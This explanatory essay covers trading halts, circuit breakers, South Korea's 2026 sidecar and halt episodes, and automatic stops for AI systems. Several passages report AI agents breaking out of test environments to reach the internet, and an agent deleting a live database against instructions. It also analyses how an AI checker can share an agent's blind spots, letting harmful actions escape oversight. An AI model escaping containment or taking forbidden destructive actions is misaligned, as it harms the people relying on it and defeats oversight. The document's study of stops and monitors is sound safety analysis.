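The slower program still relies on staff responding within minutes. With the hold, they have a day.

Some exchanges slow every order with a "speed bump". The US exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of cable, which gives its computers time to update prices before the fastest traders can exploit old ones. The delay is too short to help a human supervisor, since even a chess grandmaster needs almost 1,900 times as long to notice a checkmate. Speed bumps change which machines beat other machines, so we can't learn from them whether people would supervise a slower market better.

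### The halts of 24 August 2015

After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and funds. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) calls 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess those reforms. Share prices fell around the world that day because investors feared a slowdown in China.

According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), E-Mini futures had already fallen to their price limit, 5% below the previous close, before the main US session opened at 9:30 a.m. The exchange did not then allow them to trade any lower. SPY, the fund that tracks the same share index, had no such limit at that hour and fell further.

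After the opening, the pauses stopped trading in one security after another. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts, all in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in such funds, about 85% of the day's total. The figures agree if 1,278 was the total for all securities, because 85% of that is about 1,086.

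Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some of these products appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of what they held. Arbitrageurs normally remove such a discount by buying the fund and selling the shares it owns. If a fund worth $100 trades at $97, an arbitrageur who completes both trades earns $3. But if she buys the fund and a halt then stops her from selling the shares, a further 4% fall in the fund's price costs her almost $4. When halts are frequent, arbitrageurs may sensibly stay out, which leaves the discount in place.

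This explanation for the discounts is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The TRADE says the SEC's study concluded that opening procedures and trading rules worsened the volatility. However, *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) describes the SEC staff's note as purely factual, with little or no conjecture. Novick and colleagues work for BlackRock, which sells many of these funds and so has an interest in how people explain the discounts. They also report that the market functioned for most of the day, despite record trading and volatility, and that the trouble came in the first hour.

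Each pause stopped trading in one security, as its designers intended, but without regard to the links between a fund and the shares it holds. A pause that was safe for one security may therefore have disrupted the pricing of another.

### Why traders sell before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that a 5% fall triggered it on two of its first four days, and that China quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examines those two days, 4 and 7 January, and finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading settles what shares are worth.

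*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trading halt can make a fall in prices worse. Investors who still hold shares when trading stops can't sell them, whatever news arrives. Some therefore sell early as the market nears the limit that triggers a halt, and the price has to drop far enough to attract buyers willing to take the same risk. This brings the limit closer, which gives others a reason to sell. Traders call this the "magnet effect".

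It is another feedback loop, and a simple version shows why it strengthens near the limit:

loop gain = cost of being locked in × added chance of a halt for each 1% fall

Suppose investors would give up 1% of a share's price to avoid being locked in by a trading halt. Far from the price limit that triggers a halt, a 1% fall makes a halt 20 percentage points more likely, so buyers want a further discount of 0.2%. Close to the limit, the same fall makes a halt 60 points more likely, so they want a further 0.6%.

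| Position | Loop gain | Total fall after 1% of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the limit | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| Close to the limit | 0.6 | 2.5% |

These figures are invented, and Chen and colleagues' model is far more detailed. They used it to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which nobody can do with a real market.

They also examined trades in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to its next halt, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. This fits the theory, but a market close to its limit has already fallen a long way, and falling markets are often volatile. Volatility also rose faster and faster near the limit, which is harder to explain without a magnet effect, though other causes are still possible.

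*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within about 3% of a market-wide halt. The sample was small, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers a market-wide circuit breaker that halts all share trading for 15 minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic began. The researcher Hui Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached those four halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

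Chen recommends a wider limit for markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's. He also recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price level alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, similarly suggests basing halts on volatility. In its model, traders rush less towards these halts than towards ones based on price. Real traders might still learn to anticipate volatility-based halts.

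### South Korea in November 2026

South Korea has two brakes on its main share index, the KOSPI. A circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes if the index stays at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. A milder brake, the "sidecar", applies when share futures move by 5% for a minute. For the next five minutes it blocks program trading (orders that computers send for many shares at once) in the direction of the move, but ordinary investors can still trade.

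The sidecar is close to a direct test of the argument about speed, because it stops computers from trading while people continue. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counts 43 uses on the KOSPI by 30 July, or roughly one every three trading days, compared with 26 in the financial crisis of 2008. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar took effect, until the circuit breaker stopped the whole market.

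More of both followed in November. The table's starting levels for the sidecars come from two Korea Times reports, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) and another with the same title. The closing levels come from International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* and The Standard's *South Korean shares hit 10-month low as chipmakers slump* (2026).

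| Date | First brake of the day | KOSPI when it began | KOSPI at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Sidecar | Down 4.67% | Down 5.28% |
| 6 November | Circuit breaker | Down more than 8% | Down 6.02% |
| 20 November | Sidecar | Down 4.54% | Down 5.21% |

On 6 November the circuit breaker stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., about three minutes after the market opened. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls it the tenth such halt of the year, though other outlets counted eleven. A sidecar followed at 9:34, soon after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). By noon the index had recovered to 3.55% below the previous close, but lost part of that gain in the afternoon.

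The market ended below the level at which the brake began on both days with only a sidecar, and above it on the day of the full halt. Three days are too few to show that the halt made the difference. Prices that fall 8% in three minutes may also be more likely to bounce back than prices that drift down 4.5% over a morning.

Investors had reasons to sell that were unrelated to fast computers. They feared that US politicians would restrict AI data centres and that spending on AI would not pay off. Two makers of memory chips account for more than half of the KOSPI's value, so these fears affected the whole index. Pausing program trading for five minutes could not resolve them. Shin Se-don, an economist quoted by Lee, thought that some correction was inevitable because the market had overheated. If he is right, the price was moving towards a sensible level, and a pause that stopped the fall would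 only have delayed the correction.

Critics told Lee that the sidecar can make matters worse because unfilled orders build up during the five-minute pause and then arrive together. The United States introduced its own version in 1988 and dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could undermine price discovery.

Researchers could learn more from the many Korean cases than from three days in November by comparing days when futures fell just short of 5% with days when futures fell just past it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so the comparison would show what the sidecar does once it begins. It wouldn't measure the magnet effect, because traders who fear a sidecar may sell early on both kinds of day.

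### What people do with the time

A halt gives people time, but they need something useful to do with it. On 6 November, Korea's finance minister and the heads of its financial regulators held an emergency meeting. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea moves to avert forced stock sales* reports that they waived a rule on share-purchase loans for three months, starting the following Monday.

The rule requires an investor to hold collateral worth at least 140% of the loan. Someone who has borrowed 100 million won and holds shares worth 150 million falls short if the shares drop 8%, to 138 million. Unless the investor makes up the difference, the broker may sell the shares. Such sales lower prices and push other borrowers below 140%, which leads to more sales.

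Officials removed a link in this feedback loop by waiving the rule. Twenty minutes was too short for them to agree on the waiver and put it into effect, but the waiver protects borrowers whether prices fall slowly or quickly. It may also leave brokers with larger losses if prices don't recover.

AI companies have had similar experiences when they stopped their own tests. During OpenAI's three-day pause in July 2026, engineers repaired the damage without finding out what the agents were doing, and the agents reached the internet the day after testing resumed. When Anthropic stopped its tests later that month, its staff knew what to look for and found all three break-ins by the next day.

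### Someone has to set the limit beforehand

No official could have studied the Korean market and ordered a halt within three minutes of the opening. A stop that needs human approval can't happen faster than a person can decide, so one fast enough for an automated system has to be automatic. People then have to decide in advance what should trigger it, without knowing what the emergency will be.

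Connecting a limit to an automatic stop is easier than predicting every way a system might fail. Knight Capital's staff only needed to connect their existing $2 million limit to something that would stop the router. They could have done this without foreseeing that an old function would start sending orders again.

But an automatic brake applies even when its rule makes no sense. On 30 November the Korean exchange applied the sidecar to a rising market. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) attributes the rise partly to hopes that a government-backed fund would soon support share prices. The authorities had about 10 trillion won ready for this, according to The Korea Times' *Daily share buyback limit to be lifted for 3 months amid market rout* (2026). The brake therefore stopped computers from buying into a recovery that the government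 wanted.

The Korean rules also require a price move to last one minute before they trigger a stop. This avoids stopping the market over a single odd trade, but a crash that is over in half a second never triggers one. A shorter wait would catch more crashes but produce more false alarms.

A firm can roughly work out how many false alarms it should tolerate. Suppose it expects a failure as costly as Knight's $460 million loss once every 50 years, and an automatic stop would prevent nearly all of the damage. The stop is worth about $9.2 million a year. If each false alarm costs $100,000 in lost business, the firm can accept up to 92 a year. The calculation is harder for a whole exchange, because a halt also blocks investors who have good reasons to trade and did not cause the problem.

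### Action envelopes

False alarms matter less if people can easily undo what the machine did. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses this idea to decide how much freedom AI systems should have when they write, test and defend software. Some defensive actions, such as cutting off a computer while an intruder is copying data from it, can't wait for approval. Ghanem expects that an organisation that required approval each time would soon drop the requirement.

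He proposes a pre-authorised "action envelope". A named person who is accountable for the results defines which actions the system may take at full speed and within what bounds. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people check the records afterwards. The system needs approval for any other action, and can't take that action if there is no time to get approval.

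Suppose a company lets its system disconnect up to 20 computers at once and reviews every case within an hour. If each disconnected computer costs $500 an hour, a burst of false alarms costs at most $10,000 before the review, even if the system disconnects all 20 in a millisecond. But the same limit would hurt the company if stopping a fast worm required disconnecting 200 computers, because a system that was working correctly could still disconnect only 20 at once.

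Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The company recovered the data from a backup. In response, the firm that made the agent separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

It is sometimes hard to tell which actions are reversible. Technicians can reconnect a hospital computer in seconds, but that doesn't restore an operation the hospital cancelled while the computer was disconnected. During the WannaCry attack, some NHS trusts disrupted their own work by switching off systems that the worm had not locked. An attacker could also deliberately trigger a defence so that it disconnects the computers a company most needs. For this reason, Ghanem's criteria for letting a system act on its own include how exposed an action is to attackers, along with its consequences,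 its urgency, and how easily people can undo or verify it.

Ghanem's proposal is a design argument, and he presents its main claims as hypotheses for others to test. It suits computer security better than war, because a weapon's most important action is irreversible. His rule would let an automated weapon track a target or jam a signal at machine speed but require approval to fire. Ship defences break this rule whenever they shoot down a missile automatically, and navies accept that because the ship could be destroyed while waiting for approval.

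### Brakes that fail along with the machine

A company may want to use a second AI system as the brake, to block an agent's harmful actions before they happen. Ghanem warns that the two may have the same blind spots if developers trained them in similar ways. He writes the chance that a harmful action gets past the check as:

escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the agent's mistakes and the checker's misses tend to occur in the same situations. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and we can multiply the two averages.

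Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its actions, and the checker misses 10% of mistakes in general. In a million actions, the agent makes 10,000 mistakes, and an independent checker would let 1,000 through. But if the checker misses half of this agent's mistakes, 5,000 get through. Ghanem measures the problem by dividing the actual escape rate by the rate expected from an independent checker, which gives 5 in this example. A company could estimate this ratio by testing the checker on both the agent's own mistakes and mistakes from elsewhere.

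Ghanem cites research finding that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Nobody has yet measured whether systems that write, defend and test software all fail together. Using models from different developers helps, but the studies he describes found that it helps less than using fully independent models would.

A simple limit, such as a counter that stops an agent after 100 deleted files, avoids most of this problem because it doesn't use the agent's judgement about which files matter. But it will also stop some legitimate work, and it won't stop an agent that deletes 99 important files. Ghanem also wants a last-resort stop outside the AI systems, because someone who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that relies on it. The stop can be automatic, but he thinks a person must be responsible for deciding to trust it and for setting its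 thresholds.

### When the risk moves elsewhere

A pause or automatic stop covers only part of a system, and activity may move to the parts it doesn't cover. The Korean sidecar doesn't stop futures trading or ordinary orders. UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026) points out that US funds holding Korean shares can keep trading even when the circuit breaker has stopped the market in Seoul. The funds' prices may then move away from the value of the shares they hold. Seoul's trading day falls in the evening and night in New York, so this matters less than it would between markets with the same hours.

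Exchanges can reduce the problem by restricting prices without stopping trade. In Hong Kong, if the price of a major share is about to move too far from its level five minutes earlier, the share can trade only within a fixed price band for the next five minutes. Investors can still sell during that time, so they have less reason to sell early or use another market. But if everyone thinks the share is worth less than the bottom of the band, nobody will buy, and the band works much like a halt.

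### A market-wide stop for AI trading

Central banks are now considering whether AI trading needs its own mechanism for slowing or stopping trades. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said AI agents could make a market more volatile under stress if they respond to events in the same way. She doubts that a person can approve everything an agent does, so she asked whether authorities also need to be able to observe and contain the whole system's behaviour.

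Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She offered this as a research question, not a proposed rule. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are running experiments in simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents make them follow one another. This work could also examine whether developers can add public goals, such as stability, to the agents' objectives. Breeden said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

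A stop meant only for faulty AI would be hard to trigger correctly. US regulators needed almost five months to publish their full findings on the 2010 crash, so nobody could establish within minutes that a model was at fault in a future one. The stop would have to respond to something quicker to measure, such as prices or trading volume, and would also halt AI agents that were working properly. If those agents were the main buyers, halting them could deepen the fall, as happened in 2010 when many firms switched off their programs at once.

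AI agents might also learn to sell before the stop, perhaps faster than people do. Simulation is a good way to test this, because researchers can run the same market with and without the stop and compare how far prices fall. They could also vary how much the agents know about the limit that triggers the stop, or base that limit on volatility instead of price. Simulated agents may not behave like the ones that firms eventually use, so researchers would have to repeat the tests as the models change.
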